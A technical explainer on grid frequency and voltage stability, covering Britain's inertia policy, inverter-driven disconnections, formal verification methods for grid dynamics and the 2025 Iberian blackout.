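| 200 | 0.225 | 0.11 | 1.13 |
| 140 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 1.61 |
| 120 | 0.375 | 0.19 | 1.88 |
| 102 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 2.21 |

With 120 GVA·s of inertia and a ten-second ramp, frequency would fall to 48.8 Hz after four seconds. At that point relays would start to disconnect British customers, long before frequency reached its theoretical low point.

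Halving the ramp time reduces the drop as much as doubling the inertia, which is the main argument for replacing spinning mass with batteries. A delay before the ramp increases the drop more than a ramp of the same length, because frequency falls at the full initial rate throughout the delay. If Dynamic Containment replaced the whole 1,800 MW after its permitted half-second delay and half-second ramp, frequency would drop by 0.28 Hz with 120 GVA·s of inertia and 0.33 Hz with 102 GVA·s. The real drop would probably be larger, because the service raises its output as the frequency deviation grows and doesn't deliver full power when the deviation is small.

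### A frequency limit as a dispatch constraint

Let $u_i$ be the on-off variable for machine $i$, $S_i$ its rating and $H_i$ its *inertia constant*, the number of seconds for which its stored energy could supply its rated power. The grid's stored energy is then

$$E = \sum_i u_i H_i S_i.$$

A 500 MVA machine with an inertia constant of five seconds contributes 2.5 GVA·s, whether it runs at full or minimum output. Raising the system's inertia from 102 to 120 GVA·s would take seven or eight such machines. To add inertia, an operator may have to start a gas-fired station, run it at minimum output and pay wind farms to produce less.

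If the operator holds a total response $R$ that is larger than the loss, the response catches up with the loss before the ramp ends, and the largest drop becomes $f_0 T \Delta P^2/(4ER)$. Keeping the drop below a limit $\Delta f_{\max}$ therefore adds these constraints to the dispatch problem:

$$E R \ge \frac{f_0\,T\,\Delta P^2}{4\,\Delta f_{\max}}, \qquad R \ge \Delta P, \qquad p_i \le \Delta P \text{ for every generator } i.$$

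(Strictly, $E$ should leave out the machine that fails.) A cap on the rate of fall, $r_{\max}$, adds $E \ge f_0\,\Delta P/(2\,r_{\max})$.

The plan can also reduce the largest possible loss by holding the biggest generator below full output. With a ten-second ramp and a 0.8 Hz limit on the frequency drop, covering a loss of 1,800 MW takes 2.5 GW of response at 200 GVA·s of inertia and 4.2 GW at 120 GVA·s. Turning the largest generator down to 1,200 MW cuts the requirement at 120 GVA·s to 1.9 GW, because the required response is proportional to the square of the loss.

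The product constraint describes a convex cone, like the relaxed power flow equations, so solvers handle it well apart from the on-off variables. A proof checker can verify a finished plan with only a few multiplications for each possible failure. Proofs about the full motion of the machines are much harder. Even the simple check depends on the operator having correct values for how fast the response will actually arrive and how much power one fault can remove.

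### Britain's minimum inertia

NESO also keeps a minimum amount of inertia on the system. The old minimum was 140 GVA·s, which was meant to keep frequency from changing faster than 0.125 Hz per second, according to Utility Week. Above that rate, protection on many small generators would disconnect them. By the swing equation, 140 GVA·s meets that limit only for losses up to 700 MW. The losses in the August 2019 power cut exceeded 700 MW within about a second and set off this protection.

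The minimum later fell to 120 GVA·s, which NESO calculates has saved £258 million. The policy that Ofgem approved in May 2026 lowers it in two steps, first to 110 GVA·s and then to 102 GVA·s. NESO originally planned to complete the reduction in five weeks, but it must now run a trial of at least ten weeks and review the results against set criteria before going down to 102 GVA·s. A ten-week trial that started on approval could have ended in early August, but the decision gives no date for either step, so the 102 GVA·s minimum may not yet be in force.

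NESO argues that the change does not materially increase the remaining frequency risk over the coming year. The formula above supports this for fast response, since frequency drops only about 0.05 Hz further. But losing 1,800 MW at 102 GVA·s makes frequency fall three and a half times as fast as the old threshold, so the policy depends on small generators no longer disconnecting at that rate.

Only about a third of the 15 respondents to Ofgem's consultation favoured the change. Respondents to NESO's own consultation had raised concerns about regional inertia and oscillations, which an equation with one frequency for the whole country does not represent. NESO replied that both were outside the report's immediate scope and that it was working on them separately. In his review, Keith Bell asked for robust evidence that Dynamic Containment works in a wide range of conditions. He also called for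 investigations into whether generators, interconnectors and batteries stay connected through faults in practice, as their connection rules require.

### Inverters that follow the grid and inverters that form it

Most solar farms use *grid-following* inverters, which measure the voltage wave at their terminals and inject current in step with it. They therefore need other equipment to maintain the wave. Each inverter uses a feedback program called a *phase-locked loop* to continuously estimate the wave's timing. On a weak part of the network, the inverter's own current noticeably changes the voltage it is measuring, which can make the loop oscillate or lose track of the wave.

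A *grid-forming* inverter produces its own voltage wave and holds its timing steady for the first instants of a disturbance. If the rest of the grid slows down, the angle between the inverter's wave and the grid's grows, and power flows out of the inverter at once, as it would from a spinning machine. The software then adjusts the inverter's frequency, often by following the swing equation with an inertia the designer has chosen.

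A battery needs spare power to imitate inertia. To imitate 1 GVA·s, it has to supply an extra 15 MW when frequency falls at 0.375 Hz per second, so it can't already be discharging at its maximum. Its inverter also needs spare current. A conventional generator can carry several times its rated current for a short time, but that much current would overheat an inverter's transistors almost immediately, so the software caps it not far above the rated value. Once the current reaches that cap, the inverter no longer behaves like a spinning machine.

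Mass and windings largely determine how a conventional generator responds in the first second after a disturbance, and engineers can measure both. An inverter's response depends on control code that the manufacturer usually keeps secret. Grid operators may receive a generic library model with adjustable settings, or a sealed program that they can run but not read. A firmware update can make either one outdated. A verifier can test a sealed program on many cases, but proving a bound requires either the inverter's equations or a bound on its behaviour that someone else has justified.

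Britain is buying both grid-forming batteries and *synchronous condensers*, which are spinning machines that supply inertia and reactive power without a turbine. NESO's *Great Britain’s First Grid Forming Battery Connects in Scotland* describes an earlier round of ten contracts, five for each technology, worth £323 million. They provide 6.75 GVA·s of inertia, less than 7% of the planned minimum, although the money also buys the high fault current that protection equipment needs to detect short circuits. The Norwegian energy company Statkraft had its first grid-forming battery running in Scotland by November 2026, according to Evertiq's *Statkraft’s first grid-forming battery is operational in Scotland* (2026).

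Every grid-forming bid failed in a recent tender for contracts starting a year ahead. NESO says it did not exclude the technology and chose the most economic solution from the bids it received. *NESO announces new battery and stability deals targeting $11bn saving* (Pattanaik, 2026) reported on 3 December that NESO's next contracts covered two grid-forming batteries and six synchronous condensers. The size of the saving depends on what NESO would otherwise have bought, and over how many years.

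### What averaged simulation leaves out

Most stability studies track only the size and angle of each voltage, averaged over a cycle, in steps of a few milliseconds. This works well for large machines, whose speeds change over seconds. *Electromagnetic transient* (EMT) simulation calculates the voltage wave itself. Simulating ten seconds takes 200,000 steps of 50 microseconds, compared with 2,000 steps of five milliseconds, so engineers tend to use EMT simulation for parts of a network.

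Suppose a fault on a 50 Hz grid raises the voltage 40% above normal for one millisecond at the peak of the wave. An inverter set to trip when the instantaneous voltage passes 130% of its normal peak shuts down, even though the average (root-mean-square) voltage over that cycle rises by only 4.7%. Averaging can hide such spikes, as well as fast oscillations between the control loops of neighbouring inverters.

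Sudden changes in the wave's timing cause similar trouble. When a line trips, power takes a new route and the voltage angle at a solar farm can jump. If it jumps back by 30 degrees, the cycle in progress ends a twelfth of a cycle late. On a 60 Hz grid, an inverter that measures frequency from that one cycle gets 55.4 Hz, although no generator has slowed down. Measuring over ten cycles gives 59.5 Hz. EMT simulation can reproduce the false reading, but only if the model includes how that particular inverter measures frequency.

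### Blue Cut and Odessa

On 16 August 2016 the Blue Cut fire broke out in Southern California's Cajon Pass, near three 500 kV lines and two 287 kV lines. Troutman Energy Report's *NERC Recommends Inverter Changes* (2017) recounts that the grid lost 1,200 MW of solar generation. The fire caused short circuits on the lines, but the solar farms that stopped producing were still connected to a working grid. Many of their inverters incorrectly measured a collapse in frequency because the wave was distorted, and tripped. Others stopped injecting current because the voltage was low, a response called *momentary cessation* that planners' models had often left out. NERC recommended changes to inverter settings.

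NERC (2021) reported that on 9 May 2021 protection equipment in Odessa, Texas, cleared a fault normally, yet the grid lost more than 1,100 MW of solar power at sites up to 200 miles away. NERC's *June 2022 Odessa Disturbance* describes a nearly identical event at the same location on 4 June 2022. Conventional generators also tripped this time, and NERC's *Quick Reference Guide* puts the total loss at 2,555 MW. That was close to the largest loss the Texas grid plans for.

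The biggest cause in 2021 was a function that shut inverters down when the phase-locked loop lost track of the grid's voltage wave. According to NERC's *2022 Odessa Disturbance Webinar*, guidance from years earlier included a warning that a change in phase should not trip an inverter. The manufacturer concluded that the function duplicated other protections and now disables it by default.

ERCOT's *Odessa 2 Update* (2022) lists a solar farm, Plant B, that lost 150 MW in 2021 because of this function. Its owner had the function disabled, but the plant still lost 133 MW in 2022 because a separate function tripped the inverters when the voltage angle jumped. The manufacturer then recommended raising that function's threshold from 15 to 35 degrees or switching it off. Such protection is meant to stop a solar farm from energising a piece of network that has separated from the main grid, and the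 inverters need some form of it for certification. A model that reproduced the 2021 trip perfectly but lacked the angle-jump function would have wrongly predicted that the plant would stay connected in 2022.

Many models had gaps of this kind. *Insights from the Odessa II Power System Disturbance*, the consultancy TRC's summary of NERC's findings, lists library models that didn't match the real controls, wrong settings, missing protections and a lack of quality checks. Repairs can create new mismatches. For one type of overcurrent trip, engineers developed new switching software and tested it on real control hardware connected to a simulator. But staff had to install it at each site, and the EMT models then needed updating. Only plants that asked for the software received it, so two solar farms with the same inverters could respond differently to the same fault.

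*Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection*, a report by WECC, which oversees grid reliability in western North America, covers four more disconnections in 2024. Each followed a fault that protection equipment had cleared normally. The largest, on 25 March, removed 1,046 MW of solar and wind power across 28 units, and one in May also involved batteries.

Losses like these can cause a grid to violate the frequency constraint even when the arithmetic is right. Suppose a 50 Hz grid with 120 GVA·s of inertia holds 1,800 MW of response that ramps up over one second, and a fault removes an 1,800 MW source and 1,100 MW of solar power. The response is 1,100 MW too small, so frequency keeps falling after the ramp ends. Without further intervention, it reaches 48.8 Hz in about four and a half seconds, although the plan had a valid proof that it would meet the constraint after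 a loss of 1,800 MW.

After years of mostly voluntary guidance, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards, ordered NERC in October 2023 to write binding standards for inverter-based resources. In July 2025 FERC approved one that requires these plants to stay connected and keep exchanging current during voltage and frequency disturbances within stated limits. Other standards under the order cover recording disturbances, investigating unexpected losses of output, and sharing and validating models. The last group, which covers planning and operating studies, was due in November 2026, and the order calls for all the standards to be in force by 2030. The ride-through standard allows exemptions for some older plants whose hardware can't meet it, so operators will still have to count those plants when estimating how much output a single fault could cut off.

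## Proving that grid dynamics stay within limits

The frequency constraint for dispatch calculates the lowest frequency from one loss, one value of inertia and one speed of response. An operator knows these values only as ranges, and a relay can change the equations while frequency is still falling. A proof has to cover every combination of values in those ranges, at every moment of the disturbance.

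### Why simulation leaves gaps

According to *Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026), operators mostly check dynamics by simulating a few faults and seeing whether frequency and voltage stay within bounds.

Tests can miss a case that lies between them and is worse than either. Suppose a disturbance makes the frequency at one power station swing 0.3 Hz either side of 50 Hz once a second, with negligible damping, and an identical disturbance follows. If the second arrives 0.5 or 1.5 seconds after the first, the two swings cancel. If it arrives after one second, they add up to 0.6 Hz, which breaks a 0.5 Hz limit. An engineer who tested only delays of 0.5 and 1.5 seconds would not see the problem.

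More tests shrink the gaps between tested cases but never close them. Ten uncertain quantities with ten values each give ten billion combinations. At about 13 seconds per combination, a realistic speed for a detailed simulation of a 39-bus grid, one computer would need about 4,000 years to test them all.

### Hybrid automata

Between switching events, frequency and voltage change smoothly according to differential equations. When a relay opens a circuit breaker, the equations themselves change. A *hybrid automaton* describes both kinds of change. Odunlami, Netto and Susuki (2025), in *Hybrid dynamical systems modeling of power systems*, define it as a collection of eight items:

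$$\mathcal{H} = (Q, X, f, \text{Init}, \text{Inv}, E, G, R).$$

In a model of a region with a solar farm, the continuous state in $X$ could be the region's frequency and voltage. One relay disconnects some customers if frequency falls to 48.8 Hz, and another disconnects the solar farm if voltage rises to 110% of nominal. The set $Q$ then contains four modes: everything connected, customers off, solar farm off, or both off. Each mode has its own equations $f$, because supply and demand differ between modes. $\text{Init}$ lists the possible starting states, and $E$ lists the permitted changes of mode. The *guard* $G$ is the condition under which a change can happen, such as "frequency is at or below 48.8 Hz". The *invariant* $\text{Inv}$ is the set of states in which a mode can continue. The *reset* $R$ determines the state immediately after a change. Frequency continues from its old value,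 because spinning machines can't change speed instantly, but voltage can jump.

*Dynamic Security Analysis of Power Systems by a Sampling-Based Algorithm* (2018) already treated grid security as a question of which states such an automaton can reach. Real models need far more than four modes. In *The Iberian Blackout* (2025), a mode records which equipment is connected, each transformer's tap position, which protection has operated and which controllers have hit their limits. Twenty independent relays alone give more than a million combinations, though a given disturbance may reach only a few of them.

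### Reachability, one step at a time

*Reachability analysis* follows a whole set of states through time instead of a single one. The following example treats a 50 Hz grid as one area, with 100 to 125 GVA·s of inertia and a loss of 1.6 to 1.8 GW. Batteries do nothing for half a second, then raise their output steadily to 1.8 GW over the next half second. A relay would disconnect a factory at 49.6 Hz, so the unsafe set is any drop $x$ of 0.4 Hz or more. From the swing equation,

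$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{25\,(\Delta P - r)}{E},$$

where $\Delta P$ is the loss and $r$ the response, both in gigawatts.

1. Represent the starting set. The drop is zero, while $\Delta P$ and $E$ may take any value in their ranges.
2. Propagate it. In the first half second, frequency falls by between $25 \times 1.6/125 = 0.32$ and $25 \times 1.8/100 = 0.45$ Hz per second. The drop after half a second is therefore between 0.16 and 0.225 Hz.
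3. Over-approximate where the exact set is awkward. In the next half second the response keeps changing, so a crude enclosure lets it take any value from 0 to 1.8 GW throughout. The drop after one second is then between 0.135 and 0.45 Hz.
4. Compare the result with the unsafe set. Since 0.45 is more than 0.4, the proof fails.

This is a false alarm. The real worst case is a drop of 0.34 Hz, but the crude enclosure includes a grid whose batteries never respond. Dividing the second half-second into ten steps lowers the bound on the drop to 0.35 Hz, and the proof succeeds. Frequency can't fall further after that half-second, because the response is at least as large as the loss.

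Loose enclosures also create extra work when verifying a hybrid automaton. Once an enclosure touches a guard, the verifier has to follow the new mode too, even if no real state could reach that guard.

Oscillations make the problem worse. A generator's angle and speed, plotted against each other, trace a spiral. Suppose a verifier encloses their possible values in a box. Each time it turns the box by 45 degrees and draws a new upright box around it, the sides grow by a factor of 1.41. After eight such steps, one full turn, the sides are 16 times as long, although the true set has only rotated. Many tools therefore use *zonotopes*, shapes built by adding line segments together, because a linear equation turns one zonotope exactly into another.

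Tighter shapes take more computation. Althoff writes in *Benchmarks for the Formal Verification of Power Systems* that the computation needed by early methods grew exponentially with the number of states. Odunlami and colleagues report that for one zonotope method it grows with the fifth power of the number of states, so doubling the states multiplies the computation by 32. Adding modes also increases computation. In one set of examples with only two continuous states, the computation took 37 to 217 seconds with 9 modes and up to 56,590 seconds, nearly 16 hours, with 81.

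### How far reachability has got on grids

Althoff, Cvetković and Ilić verified a response of a 14-bus test grid in *Transient Stability Analysis by Reachable Set Computation*. In *Formal and Compositional Analysis of Power Systems using Reachable Sets*, Althoff then handled ranges of operating conditions without simplifying the equations. According to Albustami and colleagues, this work reached grids of 30 buses.

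Recent work is either much faster or somewhat more detailed. *Reachability Analysis for Power Systems with Heterogeneous Resources via Jordan Transformation* (Ajeyemi, Colot and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the faster methods and applies it to a 39-bus grid with five conventional generators and five inverters. The paper reduces this grid to a linear model with about two dozen dynamic states, constant voltages and no line losses. The method separates motions that oscillate from those that don't. It encloses the oscillating ones in discs, which don't grow when they rotate, and the others in intervals.

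The method took 0.096 seconds to bound several seconds of motion after sudden load changes at two buses, with the size of each change known only to within about 10%. Thirty detailed electromagnetic transient simulations took 384 seconds and mostly stayed inside the bounds. But frequency at the bus with the grid-following inverter went outside the bounds for about a tenth of a second, because the linear model omits the inverter's phase-locked loop. Protection systems can act within that time, so an operator would need to add a margin for this error.

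Albustami and colleagues kept the nonlinear equations, including the power balance at every bus. On a 39-bus grid with ten generators, they proved in about eight minutes that frequency stays within a ±0.5 Hz band, with at least 0.4 Hz to spare, for 2.5 seconds. But the disturbance was mild, a 2% rise in load with 1% uncertainty around the forecast, and the model left out limiters and deadbands (ranges in which a controller does not respond, by design). On a 140-bus grid, the preparatory algebra did not finish in practical time.

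They also had to choose the set of disturbances carefully. They first bounded how sharply the load could change, but those bounds allowed the load to reach about 4,000 times its normal value within 1.5 seconds. No grid is safe against that, so they proved safety only for loads close to a forecast.

### Three kinds of certificate

A certificate can prove that the grid stays within limits without tracking its state over time. It is a function of the state that meets certain conditions everywhere in a region.

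A *Lyapunov function* $V$ proves that a system settles down. It must be zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else nearby, and always decreasing along the system's motion:

$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \text{ and } \frac{dV}{dt} < 0 \text{ for } x \ne x^*.$$

Energy is the usual candidate. Consider one generator connected to a very large grid, sending half the maximum power $P_{\max}$ that its line can carry. It has an equilibrium at an angle of 30 degrees and a tipping point at 150 degrees, beyond which it loses step with the grid. With angles in radians, its potential energy is higher at the tipping point by

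$$P_{\max}\left(\cos 30^\circ - \cos 150^\circ\right) - 0.5\,P_{\max} \times \frac{2\pi}{3} \approx 0.685\,P_{\max}.$$

If a fault ends with the angle below 150 degrees and the total energy, including kinetic energy, less than 0.685 $P_{\max}$ above its equilibrium value, the angle can't reach 150 degrees, and damping brings it back to 30 degrees. The full proof needs a slightly weaker condition and an extra argument, because energy stops decreasing for an instant whenever the speed deviation is zero. The proof shows that the generator recovers, but its frequency could still leave the permitted band on the way.

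A *barrier certificate* $B$ proves that the state never enters an unsafe set. It must be zero or less at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state. Wherever $B = 0$, it must not increase under any permitted disturbance. $B$ therefore never becomes positive, so the state can't reach the unsafe set.

In the one-area model, suppose the response is immediate and supplies 3.6 GW for every hertz of drop. At a drop of 0.5 Hz it supplies 1.8 GW, which covers the largest loss, so frequency can't fall further. The function $B = x - 0.5$ is then a valid certificate for any amount of inertia and any length of time. If the response takes time to build up, this certificate fails, because frequency could reach 49.5 Hz while the response is still too weak to cover the loss. A valid certificate would have to depend on both the drop and the response at that moment, and such functions become hard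 to find as the number of states grows.

*Supermartingale certificates* deal with random disturbances. The function is never negative, is at least 1 at every unsafe state, and must not increase on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[V(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t\right] \le V(x_t).$$

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most $V(x_0)$. Suppose a battery gains one unit of charge in each five-minute period with probability 0.6 and loses one with probability 0.4, independently of earlier periods. If $k$ is its charge, $V(k) = (2/3)^k$ stays the same on average, so a battery that starts with 20 units has at most a 0.03% chance of ever running empty.

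That assumes unlimited capacity. If the battery is full at 40 units, it can't gain any more there, and $V$ rises on average by about 1.8 in 100 million per period. Adding this increase for each of the year's 105,120 periods raises the bound to about 0.22%. This bound is still useful, and it has the form that guaranteed-safe AI requires, a probability relative to a model. It also assumes that successive periods are independent, but forecast errors usually aren't.

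### Neural networks that propose certificates

Researchers train neural networks to propose Lyapunov functions. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), a network proposes a function and a solver called dReal searches a whole region for a state that violates the Lyapunov conditions. If dReal finds a possible violation, the method adds nearby states to the training data and retrains the network. If dReal proves there are no violations, the function is a valid certificate for that region.

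The solver has trouble close to the equilibrium, where the function and its rate of change both approach zero and any rounding makes their signs uncertain. The method therefore uses a separate quadratic function there.

The search also becomes slow very quickly. *Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis* (2026) replaces it, for railway power networks, with a mesh of points and a bound on how fast the functions can change between them. Ordinary simulation lacks this bound. If a quantity is at least 0.1 below its limit at every mesh point and can't change by more than 0.05 before the next one, it stays below the limit everywhere. But a full mesh with ten points per state needs $10^n$ points for $n$ states.

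*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) gives a method that avoids this growth for *monotone* systems, in which raising any state or input never lowers any later state. In the one-area model, the largest loss with the least inertia always gives the biggest drop, so checking that one corner is enough. The method likewise checks only the corners of large boxes. On a population model, it handled 100 states in about ten seconds, while a solver-based method succeeded with two states but failed to finish within 12 hours with three.

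They also trained controllers and barrier certificates for networks with the layouts of 118-, 2,383- and 13,659-bus grids, in 9.7, 30.4 and 787 seconds. The models capture little of a grid's behaviour. Each bus is an oscillator without inertia, every connection has the same basic strength, and the controller can act at every bus. The only requirement is that if all phases start below 11.25 degrees, none rises above 22.5 degrees. Without control, each phase moves towards its neighbours' phases, so the highest one never rises, and a controller that did nothing would also pass. Adding inertia would generally break monotonicity, because a heavy machine overshoots.

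The largest results for grids or grid-like networks are therefore not directly comparable:

| Method | Network | States | Computing time | Main simplifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear reachability, Ajeyemi and colleagues | 39 buses with inverters | About two dozen dynamic | 0.1 seconds | Constant voltages, no line losses, no phase-locked loop |
| Nonlinear reachability, Albustami and colleagues | 39 buses, ten generators | More than 170 algebraic, plus the generators' dynamic states | About 8 minutes | Mild load change, no limiters or deadbands |
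| Neural barrier certificate, Alavi and colleagues | Layout of a 13,659-bus grid | 13,659 | 13 minutes | No inertia, control at every bus |

Work on Lyapunov functions for grids still relies on simplified machine models. *Neural-Analytica Energy Functions for Power System Stability Analysis* (2026) combines a learned part with a conventional energy formula and certifies larger stable regions than the formula alone, but leaves more detailed models to future work. Work on learned supermartingales has mostly dealt with systems with only a few state variables.

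Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, objects that neural certificates need an accurate explicit model, need fully known dynamics, or fail to scale. Alavi and colleagues partly answer this objection because their method only queries a simulator, although users must still know that the system is monotone.

### Joining certified parts

If verifying a large grid as a whole takes too much computation, a verifier can split it into parts. The proof for each part relies on assumptions about its neighbours, and the proofs combine to cover the whole grid if every part guarantees what the others assume about it.

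Suppose area A can keep the power on a shared line within 50 MW of its schedule, provided that frequency at the border stays within 0.2 Hz of nominal. Area B can keep the border frequency within 0.2 Hz, provided that the power stays within 60 MW of schedule. Because 50 is less than 60, each area's guarantee satisfies the other's assumption. The argument would still be circular unless both areas start within their limits and each guarantee holds a moment longer than the assumption behind it. If A could only keep the power within 70 MW of schedule, the two proofs could not be combined, although the combined grid might still be safe.

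El-Guindy, Chen and Althoff, in *Compositional Transient Stability Analysis of Power Systems*, analyzed each generator and its bus as a separate part, treating the quantities at its boundary as unknown but bounded. If the computation required grows with the fifth power of the number of states, ten parts with ten states each need, in total, one ten-thousandth of the computation for a single system with 100 states. The result is looser, however, because each proof allows for combinations of boundary values that the connected grid would never produce.

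### A main controller, a monitor and a backup

Operators can use a learned controller that has no proof of its own if a runtime monitor hands control to a verified backup in time. This arrangement carries a guarantee only if engineers prove several things.

The backup needs a set of states from which it can keep the grid safe, and a barrier certificate can establish one. The monitor has to switch to the backup while the grid is still inside that set, whatever the main controller does. Suppose the backup can keep frequency above 49.5 Hz if it takes over at 49.7 Hz or higher. The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, switching takes another 0.2 seconds, and frequency can fall by up to 0.45 Hz per second. Frequency could therefore drop by 0.135 Hz before the backup acts, so the monitor must switch at 49.835 Hz. A measurement error of 0.01 Hz raises this threshold to 49.845 Hz. If switching is slower,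 the monitor has to intervene earlier, which leaves the main controller less room to save money.

The set has to include resources as well as frequency. A backup that relies on batteries is no use if the main controller has already drained them, so the monitor must also step in when their charge gets too low.

Switching between two controllers can cause instability even if each is stable on its own. Suppose each has a Lyapunov function that halves every ten seconds, but the new controller's function can start at up to three times the old one's value. If the monitor switches back and forth every five seconds, the bound grows with each switch and the proof fails. Waiting at least 16 seconds between switches prevents this growth, because the value then falls by more than a factor of three. The wait should apply only to returning to the main controller, because an emergency switch to the backup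 can't be delayed. *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2026) trains one function for each mode and uses dReal to check the conditions within the modes and at the switches.

The *safety filter* that Albustami and colleagues tested intervenes less. It leaves the existing controller in charge and changes its commands as little as possible to satisfy a barrier condition. In a simulation where load rose by 20%, voltage collapsed after 2.6 seconds without the filter. With the filter, voltage didn't collapse during the full 3.8 seconds. It still left its permitted range, because the filter had too little control over the generators. The filter also sometimes missed its 20-millisecond deadline for each step, taking up to 87 milliseconds.

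Their reachability proofs assume either that the filter does nothing or that it may issue any command within its limits. This is a sound way to prove safety, but it does not show that the filter issues good commands, because the same proof would hold for a badly designed filter with the same limits.

The backup's proof must also hold under the conditions that trigger the switch to it. If the monitor switches because inertia has fallen below 100 GVA·s, a backup whose proof covers only 100 to 125 GVA·s has no guarantee either.

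## Voltage control and the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025 all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The grid had enough generation, and its frequency was normal until the last seconds, but its voltages were too high. A certificate that covered only frequency would not have applied to the problem.

### How reactive power moves voltage

Seen from any one bus, the rest of the grid behaves roughly like a fixed voltage behind a reactance $X$. If the reactive power injected at the bus changes by $\Delta Q$, the voltage changes by about

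$$\Delta V \approx \frac{X\,\Delta Q}{V}.$$

At a 400 kV bus with $X$ = 16 ohms, losing a plant that absorbs 165 Mvar raises the voltage by $16 \times 165/400$, or 6.6 kV. On a weaker part of the network, $X$ is larger, so the same loss raises the voltage more.

Transmission lines also produce and absorb reactive power. A line's capacitance produces a nearly constant amount, while its reactance absorbs an amount that grows with the square of the current. Suppose a 400 kV line produces 60 Mvar and has a reactance of 30 ohms. When the line carries 1,000 MW, it absorbs 188 Mvar, which is 128 Mvar more than it produces. At 200 MW, it absorbs only 7.5 Mvar and supplies the remaining 52.5 Mvar to the grid. Lightly loaded lines therefore push voltages up. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) explains that this is common on sunny days, when solar panels on local networks meet much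 of the demand and less power crosses the transmission grid.

Too little reactive power can cause *voltage collapse*. A 400 kV source behind 30 ohms of reactance can deliver at most 2,667 MW to a load that takes no reactive power, at which point the voltage at the load has fallen to 283 kV. Drawing more current then lowers the voltage so much that the delivered power falls. The power flow equations have no solution for demand above 2,667 MW, so a verifier can detect the limit in advance by checking whether a solution exists.

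Runaway overvoltage comes from a surplus of reactive power. The power flow equations may still have a solution, but at voltages where relays disconnect power stations to protect their equipment. If those stations were absorbing reactive power, each disconnection raises the voltage for the others. The cascade spreads when one disconnection raises the voltage at a neighbouring station's relay by more than the remaining margin, for example by 1.1% of nominal voltage when the margin is 1%. To rule this out, a verifier needs every relay's setting as well as the power flow equations.

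Only some devices can act before the relays do. These are typical speeds from *The Iberian Blackout*, a paper on screening grids for such cascades:

| Device | Response | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Static compensators (power electronics built for voltage control) | Within about 0.1 seconds | Effective only nearby |
| Inverters in voltage control mode | Tens to a few hundred milliseconds | Someone must have selected that mode |
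| Voltage regulators on conventional generators | A few hundred milliseconds | A limiter caps how much the machine can absorb |
| Transformer tap changers | 30 to 120 seconds before each step | Too slow for a cascade |
| Manually switched reactors (coils that absorb reactive power) | About 30 seconds in the paper's tests | An operator has to decide first |

### From oscillations to blackout

Shortly after noon, power flows and voltages in Iberia began to oscillate. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the 472-page final report of the official expert panel, describes two episodes. From 12:03 to 12:08, power electronics in southern Spain drove an oscillation at 0.63 Hz. From 12:19 to 12:22, Iberia and other large areas of the European grid swung against each other at a slower 0.2 Hz.

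Spanish and French operators reduced exports between the two countries and reconnected lines within Spain. This damped the oscillations but raised the voltage, because the lines carried less power and each reconnected line added capacitance. Operators had also disconnected some reactors when the oscillations pulled voltages down.

At 12:32 voltages on the 400 kV network were still below 420 kV. According to Digital Substation, the operators' coordination calculations had found the grid N-1 secure throughout the morning. The next 90 seconds, in the timeline from Power Magazine and ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, went as follows:

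| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW; smaller wind and solar units reduce output or disconnect, removing another 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | A further 928 MW of wind and solar begins to disconnect across five provinces |
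| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France open |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects |

The Granada plants had been absorbing 165 Mvar. Modern Power Systems reports that when the plants tripped, the 400 kV grid there was at 417.9 kV, only 4.5% above nominal. The relay that tripped them was on the 220 kV side of the transformer, where a fixed tap setting made the voltage higher relative to nominal.

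Each later loss of generation removed both reactive power absorption and active power. More active power then had to flow in from France, which increased the difference in voltage phase angle across the border. Once that difference passed the stability limit, Iberia lost synchronism with the rest of the European grid, and protection systems opened the cross-border lines.

### Why load shedding could not stop it

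Both countries had automatic schemes that disconnect pumps and customers when frequency falls, and Power Magazine reports that these worked as designed. But high voltage was disconnecting the generators, and disconnecting customers raises the voltage further by reducing the load on the lines. It also removes the power supplied by solar panels in the disconnected neighbourhoods.

*The Iberian Blackout* reproduces this effect on a synthetic 2,000-bus grid. After one area separated from the rest, relays disconnected 6.6 GW of demand in half a second. Voltages at the renewable plants rose to 31% above nominal, and all the remaining plants tripped.

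UKERC quotes the panel's finding that even "significantly higher inertia values" would not have prevented the loss of synchronism. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

### The main causes

Spain's rules allowed its 400 kV network to reach 435 kV on occasion, while Portugal's limit was 420 kV. Spanish generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Spain's network could therefore be within its voltage limit while some plants were close to disconnecting.

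Most large renewable plants ran at *fixed power factor*, which keeps reactive power in constant proportion to active power, whatever the voltage. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 Mvar for every megawatt it produces, so the 500 MW reduction removed about 100 Mvar of absorption while voltages were already rising. Just before that rise, according to *The Iberian Blackout*, fixed-power-factor plants in southern Spain were absorbing 2.3 gigavars (Gvar), connected reactors 1.3 Gvar and conventional units only 0.07 Gvar. Most of the absorption therefore came from plants that would stop absorbing if they tripped.

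Conventional generators above 30 MW were supposed to adjust their reactive power to the voltage, using a formula in a procedure from 2000. The operator checked compliance only afterwards, and a generator passed if 9 of 12 samples in an hour met the requirement. The procedure did not specify how fast the response had to be. On the morning of the blackout, several generators met the reference value in less than 75% of samples, but the panel did not determine whether they had broken the rules.

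Reactors could also absorb reactive power, but only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had to connect the rest by hand, which the panel judged too slow for the final 38 seconds.

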